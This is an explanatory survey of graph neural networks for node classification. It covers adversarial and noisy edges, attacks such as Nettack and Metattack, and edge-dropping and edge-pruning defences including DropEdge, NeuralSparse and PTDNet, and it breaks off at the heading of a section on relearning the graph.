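# Edge dropping and graph structure learning as defences against noisy or attacked graphs in node classification

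## How a graph neural network uses edges, and how bad edges mislead it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected in pairs by links (edges). For each node, it computes a list of numbers, called the node's representation, by repeatedly combining the node's own numbers with those of its neighbours. Using neighbours' numbers often makes the model more accurate, but a wrong edge adds wrong information to a node's representation. To limit this harm, some methods delete edges at random during training, some train a small network to decide which edges to keep, and some re-estimate the whole graph.

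Most of this work concerns node classification, in which a model is given a graph and the labels of a few nodes and predicts the labels of the rest. The usual test case is Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven topics and has 1,433 features that record the words it contains. In the standard set-up, the model is given the topics of only 20 papers per topic, 140 in all, and predicts the rest from the papers' words and citations.

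### The GCN layer

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that nearly everyone in this field uses as the undefended baseline, the graph convolutional network or GCN. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges. Its entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of a citation, so $A$ is symmetric. Adding the identity matrix gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, which links every node to itself (a self-loop) so that a paper's own words count along with its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree, which is its number of links including the self-loop. Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation after $l$ layers,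 and $H^{(0)}$ is the table of word features. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Written out for a single node $i$, the same layer is

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over $i$ itself and its neighbours, and $\tilde{d}_i$ is the degree of $i$ counting the self-loop. The weight on a neighbour depends on two degrees and on nothing else. No term asks whether $j$ resembles $i$, so an edge counts in full as soon as it stands in the table. A wrong neighbour with few links of its own even counts for more than a well-connected one.

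With two such layers, the usual number, the prediction for a paper uses information from papers up to two citations away. On Cora, the two-layer GCN classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for a network that used only the words and no edges. The gap was smaller on Pubmed, another citation graph (79.0% against 71.4%). Any method that removes edges could lose some of that gain.

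### What a wrong neighbour does to an average

Suppose, as a simple example, that nodes in one class carry the value +1, nodes in the other carry −1, and the layer averages each node's own value (through a self-loop) with its neighbours' values. A +1 node with three neighbours of its own class gets an average of 1. Adding one wrong edge, to a −1 node, lowers the average to 0.6. Four wrong edges lower it to 0, and five lower it to about −0.11, which has the sign of the other class.

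In general a node with $d$ good neighbours and $k$ wrong ones averages $(d+1-k)/(d+1+k)$, so the sign flips once $k$ exceeds $d+1$. The number of wrong edges a node can absorb therefore depends on how many good ones it started with:

| Wrong edges added | 1 good neighbour | 3 good neighbours | 30 good neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
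| 5 | −0.43 | −0.11 | 0.72 |

Cora's papers have about four links each on average, so most of them sit towards the left of this table.

Real GCNs are more fragile than the example suggests, because real features are not confined to +1 and −1. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem using the breakdown point, a term from robust statistics for the smallest share of bad inputs that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A weighted mean over $n$ inputs has the lowest possible breakdown point, $1/(n+1)$, because one extreme input is enough, while a median has a breakdown point of one half. The theory overstates the danger for citation graphs, whose features cannot be infinitely large, but the paper's experiment does not depend on that assumption. The researchers trained a two-layer GCN and then tried every possible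 change of one edge at every node. On Cora, adding a single well-chosen edge changed the prediction for 79.6% of nodes, while deleting one did so for only 14.3%. One added edge was enough even for a node with twelve links whose two-step neighbourhood all shared its class.

Nodes with a higher degree, meaning more neighbours, are still generally harder to attack. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) searched for the fewest edge changes that would make a GCN misclassify each node in Cora and in Citeseer, a similar citation graph, and the number rose with degree. The relation is loose, though, and many nodes were misclassified after fewer changes than half their number of neighbours.

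### Three kinds of bad edge

An edge can be genuine and still useless for the task. A paper on neural networks may cite a theory paper for one lemma, and that citation is a poor guide to the paper's topic. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2021) call such edges task-irrelevant in *Learning to Drop*. As possible examples, they counted the cross-label edges in Cora, which join papers with different topics. There are 1,011 of these, nearly a fifth of the total, and 4,418 edges that join papers with the same topic. When the researchers deleted edges at random from each group and ran a GCN on the remaining graph, accuracy rose as more cross-label edges were removed. This is fair evidence that cross-label edges reduce accuracy, but the method is not a practical defence because sorting the edges requires the label of every paper, which is what the model is meant to predict.

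Other edges are errors, as when software that reads reference lists matches a citation to the wrong paper. If Cora's seven topics were equal in size, six out of seven random links would join papers on different topics. Random errors therefore also add mostly cross-label edges, but these are spread thinly over the graph.

Attackers also plant bad edges. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point to spammers who feed false information into social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. A planted edge may look much like an erroneous one, but the attacker chose it for its effect, and the paper's experiments show how much that choice matters. They used Cora-ML, a related graph of 2,810 papers, and limited the number of changes to the target node's degree plus two. A GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly on the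 clean graph, 61% after the researchers linked each target to random nodes of other classes, and 1% after their own attack, which could also alter a paper's words. A method that copes well with random errors may thus be of little use against an attacker, so it needs separate tests for each.

### When a cross-label edge does no harm

All of this assumes that linked nodes tend to share a label, which is called homophily. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) measures homophily as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, which is 0.81 for Cora. Graphs with a low share show heterophily, and edges between nodes with different labels are normal in them.

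In their toy graph, every blue node has the value 0 and links only to orange nodes, while every orange node has the value 1 and links only to blue nodes. Averaging over neighbours turns all the blue nodes into 1 and all the orange nodes into 0, so the classes are as easy to separate as before. A method that deleted every cross-label edge here would delete every edge in the graph. For classes to stay separable more generally, nodes of one class should have similar mixtures of neighbours, and the mixtures should differ between classes. Under that condition, and assuming each node's neighbours are independent draws from its class's mixture, Ma and colleagues prove that the probability of a node's average being far from the typical value for its class shrinks exponentially as the node's degree grows.

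Real data partly support this. Chameleon and Squirrel, two standard heterophilous graphs, have homophily of 0.23 and 0.22. After careful tuning, a plain GCN reached 68.0% and 54.5% accuracy on them, compared with 48.1% and 31.7% for a network that doesn't use edges. It also beat several models designed for heterophily. High homophily doesn't guarantee success either. In *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) construct a graph in which a node's class depends on whether it lies more than five steps from one particular node. Almost every edge joins nodes of the same class, yet a model with only a few layers cannot solve the task.

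A cross-label edge is a useful warning sign on a graph like Cora, but misleading elsewhere. Effective attacks also depend on the type of graph. According to *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), they mostly add cross-label edges on homophilous graphs, while on heterophilous graphs the damaging change can raise or lower the proportion of cross-label edges, depending on the degrees of the two nodes.

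### How researchers describe an attack

A poisoning attack alters the graph before the model is trained, while an evasion attack alters it afterwards, when the weights are fixed. Which one is realistic depends on whether the test nodes are present during training. In the transductive setting, the usual one for Cora, the unlabelled nodes and their edges are in the graph during training and only their labels are missing, so anyone who tampers with the test nodes also tampers with the training data. In the inductive setting, the model has to classify nodes that were absent during training. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) therefore pairs poisoning with transductive learning and evasion with inductive learning. It also separates local attacks, which aim to change the prediction for one chosen node, from global attacks, which aim to lower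 accuracy over the whole test set.

Every attack has a perturbation budget, the number or share of edges the attacker may change. For a global attack it is usually a few per cent of all edges, and for a local one it often scales with the target's degree. The budget is meant to keep changes too small to alter the right answer, but on sparse graphs it may not. In the averaging example, a node with three neighbours of its original class and five of the other arguably belongs to the other class after the attack. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested this on synthetic graphs, where they knew the rule that generated the edges and could compute each node's most probable class. For most nodes, the usual budgets allowed many altered graphs in which the most probable class had changed. A model that keeps its original prediction on such a graph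 is counted as robust although it is wrong. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness, and every GNN they examined showed it. Some of the robustness in published results may be over-robustness.

Zügner and colleagues presented Nettack, the first attack on GNNs for node classification, in 2018. The same Munich group also developed Metattack, the first global poisoning attack on these models. Nettack is local, meaning that it tries to make a model misclassify one chosen node. It nearly always succeeded, and high degree gave little protection. The GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with at most five links and 5% of those with more than a hundred. However, the attack's budget grew with degree in these tests, which offsets much of the advantage of having many neighbours. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack among the attacks it compares.

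*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack that aims to make the trained model worse over the whole graph. Changing 5% of the edges of Cora-ML raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, changing the same share of edges made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the graph. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of the changes added edges between nodes with different labels. That pattern cannot fully explain the damage, because a cruder attack that used all the true labels to add such edges and remove same-label ones raised the error only to 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann left open what made their edges so harmful.

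### Trouble that comes with depth

Two other problems arise even when every edge is sound, and both come up often in arguments for and against removing edges. Over-smoothing occurs when node representations become more alike as layers are added, until the classes are hard to tell apart. Over-squashing, a term from *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020), occurs when a rapidly growing neighbourhood has to fit into a representation of fixed size, which loses information from distant nodes.

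Adding layers makes a plain GCN less accurate. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, measured 77.1% accuracy on Cora with two layers, 74.3% with four and 36.0% with eight. It is less clear whether over-smoothing causes the drop. Models built to prevent over-smoothing stayed accurate at much greater depth but gained little from the extra layers, and Kormann and colleagues suspect that distant nodes on these graphs mostly provide no useful information. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also caution against assuming that over-smoothing is the cause, since vanishing gradients (training signals that fade before they reach the early layers) and overfitting can lower accuracy in deep models.

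### What changing the edges is supposed to achieve

Proposals to change edges rest on three different claims. The first is that varying the graph during training reduces overfitting, which is part of the case for random edge dropping as in DropEdge. If that is right, accuracy should improve on ordinary test nodes even when nothing is wrong with the edges. The second is that pruning removes noise, the stated purpose of learned methods such as NeuralSparse and PTDNet. In that case, most of the edges removed should be bad ones, and the benefit should grow as the graph gets noisier. The third is that changing the edges defends against attacks, the purpose of Pro-GNN, which re-estimates the graph while it trains the classifier. A defence has to work when an attacker chooses the edges, even one who knows how the defence works.

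## Dropping edges at random and learning which edges to drop

DropEdge deletes edges at random during training and uses the full graph for prediction. NeuralSparse and PTDNet train a second network to choose which edges to drop, and that network keeps pruning after training. The difference matters for any claim about noise or attacks, because a bad edge left in the graph at test time still affects the average over a node's neighbours.

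### DropEdge

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *DropEdge*, introduced random edge dropping as a remedy for overfitting and over-smoothing in deep GCNs. Take a graph with $V$ edges and a drop rate $p$. Each training epoch, which is one pass through the training data, has five steps:

1. Sample $Vp$ of the edges at random.
2. Delete them by setting their entries in the adjacency matrix $A$ to zero.
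3. Renormalise: add the self-loops and recompute every node's degree from the remaining edges, so that the GCN's weights $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$ fit the thinner graph.
4. Run the GCN on this graph, compute the loss on the labelled nodes and update the model's weights.
5. Put all the edges back and draw a new sample for the next epoch.

For validation and testing, Rong and colleagues switch the dropping off and use the original graph.

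In one experiment on Cora, Rong and colleagues used a drop rate of 0.8, which leaves about 1,086 of the 5,429 edges in each epoch. Each edge appears in about 40 of 200 epochs. The model therefore trains on many different graphs and cannot rely on any one edge, much as an image classifier trains on rotated and cropped copies of the same photograph. They also argue that node representations mix more slowly in graphs with fewer edges, and support this with a theorem about over-smoothing.

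DropEdge can protect a model only through the weights that the model learns on the thinned graphs. At test time, a node with more wrong neighbours than good ones still has all of them. Random deletion doesn't clean the graph during training either, because cross-label edges make up, on average, the same share of the surviving edges as of the full graph.

In a layer-wise variant, each layer of the GCN gets its own random sample of edges. On Cora this lowered the training loss further but left the validation loss about the same. Rong and colleagues prefer one shared sample for all layers, since the variant takes longer and risks more overfitting.

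Dropout, which inspired DropEdge's name, sets random entries of the node features to zero and leaves the graph unchanged. The two can be used together, and on a four-layer GCN the combination gave a lower validation loss than either did alone. Node sampling, as in GraphSAGE and FastGCN, removes nodes along with all their edges, and was originally meant to split large graphs into batches small enough to process. DropEdge can keep every node and its features, and it samples all the edges at once. Graphs with fewer edges also take less memory. A 32-layer model that ran out of memory on Pubmed could run with DropEdge.

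### The mismatch between training and testing

Rong and colleagues argue that DropEdge is unbiased because random deletion shrinks the expected sum over a node's neighbours by a constant factor, which renormalising removes. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2026) disagree in *RADE*. They argue that correcting for a single factor is enough when a model only adds up the neighbours' messages, but not in a GCN, where the weight on each edge depends on the degrees of both its ends, and these degrees also change at random.

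The self-loop shows the problem most simply. A GCN gives a node's own features the weight $1/\tilde{d}_i$, which is 0.2 for a node with four links. If each of a node's $d$ links disappears independently with probability $p$, the average weight during training is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,d+1}}{(d+1)(1-p)},$$

or about 0.39 for four links and a drop rate of one half. The node's own features therefore count almost twice as much in training as they do at test time. On a graph with many bad edges this shift could even be useful, since it teaches the model to rely more on a node's own features, but it is a side effect that nobody chose.

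RADE corrects the shift and also adds random edges. During training it deletes each existing edge with probability $p$ and links each unconnected pair of nodes with probability $q$. It rescales the messages on the surviving edges so that each edge's average contribution equals its contribution on the full graph. With plain summation and $p = 1/2$, for instance, every surviving message is doubled. One variant, RADE-OF, subtracts the non-neighbours' average message so that the added edges cancel out on average and the model can use the original graph at test time. The other variant, RADE-OFS, keeps the average effect of the added edges at test time, which gives distant nodes a more direct route to each other and is meant to relieve over-squashing.

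After each batch, RADE compares the gradient of its regularising effect with the gradient of the classification loss, and raises or lowers the rates $p$ and $q$ to bring the two gradients to a similar size. A further penalty keeps $q$ from adding too many new edges. When Saber and Salehi-Abari fixed the rates and left out the corrections, the score on Flickr, one of their larger test graphs, fell by 2.9 points.

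At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ equals the share of node pairs that already have a link, so RADE removes half the edges and adds about as many random ones as the original graph had. On a graph such as Cora, most of those new edges would join nodes of different classes, as random errors do. Any gain from RADE on clean data therefore comes from regularisation rather than from removing noise.

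Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Buffer*, start from the observation that DropEdge helps so little in practice that benchmark studies usually leave it out of their searches for good settings. They split the loss that DropEdge minimises into two parts:

$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid G)\,\|\,Q(y\mid G)\big)}_{\text{error on the full graph}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log Q(y\mid G)-\log Q(y\mid \tilde{G})\big]}_{\text{sensitivity to missing edges}}.$$

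Here $P$ is the true distribution of a node's label, $Q$ is the model's prediction, $G$ is the node's full neighbourhood and $\tilde{G}$ is the thinned one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When Lee and colleagues measured both parts on Pubmed's test nodes, DropEdge reduced the sensitivity but increased the error, and accuracy barely changed. They found the same pattern on all their datasets and attribute it to the GNN layer, whose output changes with the graph even when its input does not.

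Their remedy is to train a GNN without DropEdge, freeze it, and then add a small block to each layer. The block computes $(D+I)^{-1}H^{(0:l-1)}W^{(l)}$, where $D$ holds the degrees and $H^{(0:l-1)}$ joins together all the representations from earlier layers. Only the block is trained with DropEdge. It is trained to preserve the frozen model's predictions on the labelled nodes and to make predictions on the full and thinned graphs agree. When a node loses edges, its degree falls and the block's output grows, which lets it compensate for the missing neighbours. If a node goes from four edges to two, for example, the factor $(D+I)^{-1}$ rises from 1/5 to 1/3. Because the original model is unchanged, a user can remove the block at any time.

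The two successors make random dropping a better regulariser, but they don't remove edges at test time, so the model still aggregates over every edge in the test graph.

### Why a choice of edges is hard to train

Learning which edges to drop is harder than dropping them at random. Training a neural network adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which requires calculating how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. Suppose a network gives each edge a score and keeps the edge if the score is above a threshold. A slightly higher score usually doesn't change whether the edge is kept, so it doesn't change the loss. The gradient with respect to the score is therefore zero except at the threshold, where it is undefined, and training can't use it to improve the scores. Drawing the edge at random, with a probability that depends on the score, doesn't solve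 this, because the edge is still either kept or dropped.

One way around the problem is to sample many random choices and make the ones that lower the loss more likely. This score-function estimator gives the correct gradient on average, but it is very noisy, and the noise grows with the number of choices, so it is poorly suited to a graph with thousands of edges.

NeuralSparse uses a different solution, the Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed for choices among a fixed set of options. It builds on an older trick for sampling. To pick option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, one can add random noise $g_i$ to each $\log \pi_i$ and take the option with the largest total, provided that $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ with $u_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All the randomness now sits in the noise, which doesn't depend on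 anything the network learns. What remains is the step of taking the largest total, and Jang and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result is a set of weights that add up to one, and a small change in any $\pi_i$ now changes all of them slightly. The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely the weights approximate a choice of a single option. Near zero, one option gets almost all the weight, but the gradients vary widely from sample to sample. At high temperatures the gradients are steady, but the weights are nearly equal and no option stands out. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, which they call annealing. Maddison and colleagues independently found the same distribution and named it the concrete distribution, the term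 that PTDNet uses.

### NeuralSparse

Zheng, Zong and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Neural Sparsification*, put a scoring network in front of an ordinary GNN. The scoring network produces a thinner graph $g$ from the input graph $G$, and the GNN predicts the labels $Y$ from $g$. In their notation,

$$P(Y\mid G)\;\approx\;\sum_{g} Q_\theta(Y\mid g)\,Q_\phi(g\mid G),$$

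where $\theta$ stands for the GNN's weights and $\phi$ for those of the scoring network. No computer could add up every possible subgraph, so the method samples one or a few.

For a node $u$, the sampling works like this:

1. A small neural network looks at the features of $u$, the features of a neighbour $v$ and any features of the edge between them, and returns a score $z_{u,v}$. It does this for every neighbour.
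2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_{u,v}$ that add up to one over the neighbours of $u$.
3. The Gumbel-Softmax draws one neighbour from these probabilities, and the edge to that neighbour goes into the thinner graph.
4. The third step repeats until it has run $k$ times, so that $u$ chooses at most $k$ edges.

Suppose $u$ has three neighbours with scores 2, 1 and −1. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the random noise is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 produces weights of 0.56, 0.41 and 0.03, which mostly blend the first two neighbours. At a temperature of 0.05, the same noise gives the first neighbour more than 99% of the weight.

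Zheng and colleagues set the temperature to $\max(0.05, e^{-rp})$, where $p is now the epoch number and $r$ is the cooling rate, and search for the best $r$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-1}$. With $r = 0.01$, the temperature reaches its floor after about 300 epochs, but with $r = 10^{-5}$ it is still close to 1 by then, so the method reweights edges more than it selects them.

The classification loss trains both networks together, so nobody has to label edges as good or bad. Scoring takes one pass over the edges and sampling takes $k$ more, so the running time is $O(km)$ for a graph with $m$ edges. Since every edge goes through the same scoring network, the number of weights doesn't grow with the graph, and the trained network can score edges in a graph it has never seen and prune the test graph in the same way.

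The limit $k$ is a guess about how many useful neighbours a node has. Zheng and colleagues used 30 for Reddit, a large graph of forum posts, but only 5 for Cora and 3 for Citeseer. On a graph of financial transactions, performance rose with $k$ up to a point, then fell as more irrelevant neighbours were included. Cora's papers have only about four edges on average, so a limit of five would remove no edges from most of them if every draw picked a different edge. The paper describes the sampling as working this way, but its pseudocode draws from the same probabilities each time and merges repeats. With that pseudocode, a node with four equally likely neighbours keeps about three of them after five draws.

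A less obvious drawback of the softmax is that it scores a node's neighbours only relative to each other, so a node keeps at least one link even if all of its links are wrong.

Pruning results give direct evidence that the scoring network learns something about labels. In the supplement to *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Neural Sparsification*, pruning raised the share of edges that join nodes of the same class from 82.2% to 93.1% on Cora and from 73.1% to 87.4% on Citeseer, while two methods that prune by graph structure alone changed it by less than three percentage points in either direction. The gain on Reddit was smaller, from 53.1% to 59.6%, so about two in five remaining edges still joined different classes.

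The scoring network for Cora takes in the word lists of the two papers an edge joins, 2,866 numbers in total, and has 32 hidden units. It therefore has about 92,000 weights, trained on the labels of 140 papers. The researchers tested whether these extra weights explained the improvement by shrinking both networks until together they were no larger than the original GCN. Accuracy on Cora hardly changed (82.0% against 82.1%), although the main paper reports 83.7% for the full-size version.

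### PTDNet

Luo and colleagues consider the limit of $k$ edges too rigid, so their PTDNet removes it. Each edge gets its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix. A gate of 0 deletes the edge, 1 leaves it unchanged, and values in between weaken it. A node can therefore lose any number of its neighbours, from none to all.

Each layer of the GNN has its own set of gates. A small network takes the current representations of two connected nodes and outputs a score $\alpha$ for the edge between them. The first layer scores an edge using the nodes' raw features, and the next layer can score it again using the first layer's output, which includes information from neighbouring nodes. The same citation may therefore be kept in one layer and dropped in the other.

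Turning the score into a gate again requires a smooth form of random choice. With only two options, keep or drop, the Gumbel-Softmax becomes the binary concrete distribution:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \alpha}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \text{ uniform between 0 and 1},$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. This has a flaw for pruning. The value of $s$ can come very close to 0 but never reaches it, so every edge would keep some influence.

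PTDNet takes its answer from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, who wanted to delete weights from ordinary neural networks. They stretch $s$ to a slightly wider range, from a lower limit $\gamma$ below 0 to an upper limit $\zeta$ above 1, and then clip whatever falls outside:

$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0, \bar{s})\big).$$

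Values below 0 become exactly 0, and values above 1 become exactly 1. Between 0 and 1, the gate varies smoothly with the score, so training can adjust it.

The probability that an edge disappears completely follows from these formulas. Take stretch limits of −0.1 and 1.1, which Louizos and colleagues use in an illustration, and a temperature of 2/3. The stretched value is $1.2s - 0.1$, so the gate is 0 whenever $s$ is at most 1/12. Solving for the random number $\epsilon$ gives

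$$P(z=0) = \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \alpha\right) = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{11} - \alpha\right) \approx \sigma(-1.60-\alpha).$$

This is about 0.17 at a score of 0 and about 0.80 at a score of −3. The last column of the table below shows the gate without noise, which is how Louizos and colleagues compute it after training.

| Score $\alpha$ | Gate exactly 0 | Gate in between | Gate exactly 1 | Gate without noise |
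|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1 |

Without noise, any edge with a score below about −2.4 is permanently removed, and an edge with a score of 0 stays in the graph at half its weight.

Left to the classification loss alone, the gates would have little reason to close. PTDNet therefore adds a penalty equal to the expected number of open gates, summed over all edges and layers:

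$$R_c = \sum_{l}\sum_{(u,v)} \big(1 - P(z^{l}_{u,v}=0)\big).$$

An edge with a score of 0 adds 0.83 to this total, and one with a score of −3 adds 0.20. An edge is worth keeping only if it lowers the classification loss enough to offset what it adds to the total. Because the probability has an exact formula, training can follow its gradient without sampling.

### Penalising links between communities

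The gates handle edges one at a time. Luo and colleagues add a second penalty that depends on the whole graph. They assume that nodes in different communities tend to have different labels. If a graph consists of a few separate, densely linked groups, many rows of its adjacency matrix are nearly the same, and the matrix has a low rank (the number of linearly independent rows). Links between groups make these rows less alike and raise the rank.

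Minimising the rank directly is computationally intractable, so PTDNet instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Unlike the rank, their sum changes smoothly as edges weaken.

The standard formula for the nuclear norm's gradient divides by differences between squared singular values, so the result becomes very large when two of them are close. To avoid this, PTDNet computes the singular values and vectors with a full singular value decomposition but backpropagates through power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until it settles on the strongest direction. The procedure then subtracts that direction's contribution from the matrix and looks for the next. To save time, it stops after the $K$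 largest singular values and penalises only their sum, known as the Ky Fan $K$-norm.

The shortcut can miss most of an added edge's effect on the nuclear norm. For example, if a graph consists of two separate triangles and every node has a self-loop, its adjacency matrix has rank 2. The two non-zero singular values are both 3, so the nuclear norm is 6. Adding one edge between the triangles raises the rank to 4 and the nuclear norm to about 7.46, but the sum of the two largest singular values rises only to about 6.15. The rest of the increase is in the smaller singular values, which the approximation ignores when $K$ is 2.

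The penalty still had some effect in practice. On a synthetic graph, 21.1% of edges ran between communities. PTDNet reduced this share to 20.6% with the edge-count penalty alone, 18.9% with the nuclear norm alone and 19.0% with both. The changes were modest, and most links between communities survived. Larger values of $K$ improved accuracy but took longer, and even a small $K$ did fairly well.

The user must set the strength of both penalties, and the right setting depends on how noisy the graph is. In synthetic graphs, the best weight on the edge-count penalty was 0.01 when 85% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and 1.0 when only half did. Users usually don't know this share for a new graph, so they have to find the weight by trial on validation nodes.

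Like NeuralSparse, PTDNet prunes the test graph, and its networks can handle graphs that were absent from training. Scoring takes time proportional to the number of edges. On a synthetic graph, the average gate value for edges between nodes with different labels fell below that for edges between nodes with the same label during training, around both training and test nodes. Luo and colleagues also report that PTDNet's advantage over a plain GCN grows as they add random edges to Cora.

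### ADEdgeDrop

*ADEdgeDrop* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains its edge selector adversarially. The selector is a GNN that runs on the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and links two nodes when their corresponding edges share an endpoint. This lets the selector take nearby edges into account when it evaluates an edge.

The selector does not learn from the class labels directly. Its target is 1 for an edge whose two ends have similar features and 0 for any other, with a threshold $\mu$ on the similarity. Training then solves

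$$\min_{\omega}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\omega(X_{lg}, A_{lg}) + \delta,\; S\big),$$

where $f_\omega$ is the selector, $X_{lg}$ and $A_{lg}$ are the features and adjacency matrix of the line graph, $S$ holds the targets and $\delta$ is noise added to the selector's output. In each round, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It changes $\delta$ several times in the direction that makes the selector's loss worse, each time pulling it back within the limit $\epsilon$. This is projected gradient descent, a standard way to construct attacks.
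2. It removes every edge whose disturbed score is below $\mu$.
3. It updates the selector so that it does better against the noise.
4. It trains the main GNN on the edges that are left, and uses the resulting node representations to refresh the features of the line graph.

The word "adversarial" could mislead here, because the opponent disturbs the selector's scores but never adds an edge or changes a paper's words. A method that withstands this opponent may still fail against an attacker who tampers with the graph itself.

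The noise does seem to matter, though. Without it, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, Chameleon, where most edges join nodes of different classes, it fell from 50.1% to 36.8%, below the 48.2% of a plain GCN. A rule that keeps only links between similar nodes suits such a graph poorly, and the noise may help by stopping the selector from following the rule too closely.

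ADEdgeDrop learns which edges to drop, but Chen and colleagues state that for their main results they removed edges only in training and tested on the complete graph, as DropEdge does. In a separate experiment, they trained a plain GCN on the pruned graph. On all eight datasets, this GCN beat one trained on a graph with the same number of edges removed at random, but it beat one trained on the full graph on only three.

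The line graph can also get very large. Its number of links is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i d_i^2$ minus the number of edges in the original graph, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, so a single node with 1,000 edges adds about half a million links. For dense graphs, Chen and colleagues discard edges between dissimilar nodes, then build the line graph from the rest.

### Newer ways to choose edges

Recent work also lets a selector add edges. *Gumbel-MPNN* (2025) gives each candidate edge a probability, calculated from the features of its two ends, and trains these probabilities with the Gumbel-Softmax. The candidates can include pairs of nodes that had no link before, which brings the method close to graph structure learning. An optional term in the loss favours new edges between nodes with the same label, which assumes homophily. Computation grows with the number of candidates, so the method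 narrows them down beforehand.

*Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) scores each edge by how much it contributed to a GNN's predictions. The score is the Shapley value, which in game theory measures a player's contribution averaged over the different groups the player could join. Here the players are edges, and those that lower the model's confidence in its prediction get negative values and are pruned first. But if planted edges have made the model confident in a wrong answer, the edges that lower its confidence may be the good ones.

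Other methods prune edges mainly for speed. *Not All Neighbors Matter* (2026) tested four sparsification methods as a step before training, across several GNNs and graph sizes. Accuracy often stayed the same and sometimes improved. Many edges are evidently redundant for these tasks, so if a model stays accurate after pruning, that is weak evidence that the deleted edges were harmful.

The table compares the methods whose algorithms appear above in full, with $m$ for the number of edges.

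| Method | What guides the choice | Prunes at test time | Can add edges | Works on unseen graphs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropEdge | Chance | No | No | Yes, if the backbone does | Very little; thinner graphs save memory |
| Aggregation Buffer | Chance | No, but the added block stays active | No | Yes, if the backbone does | A second round of training |
| RADE | Chance, at rates that adapt during training | No; RADE-OFS keeps the average effect of added edges | Yes, at random | Yes, if the backbone does | Correcting messages and updating the rates |
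| NeuralSparse | Node and edge features, through the classification loss | Yes | No | Yes | $O(km)$ |
| PTDNet | Node representations, through the classification loss and two penalties | Yes | No | Yes | $O(m)$ at test time; singular value decompositions in training |
| ADEdgeDrop | Similarity of node features, under worst-case noise | No, in the main results | No | Yes, if the backbone does | A second GNN on the line graph during training |

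## Cleaning or relearning the whole graph

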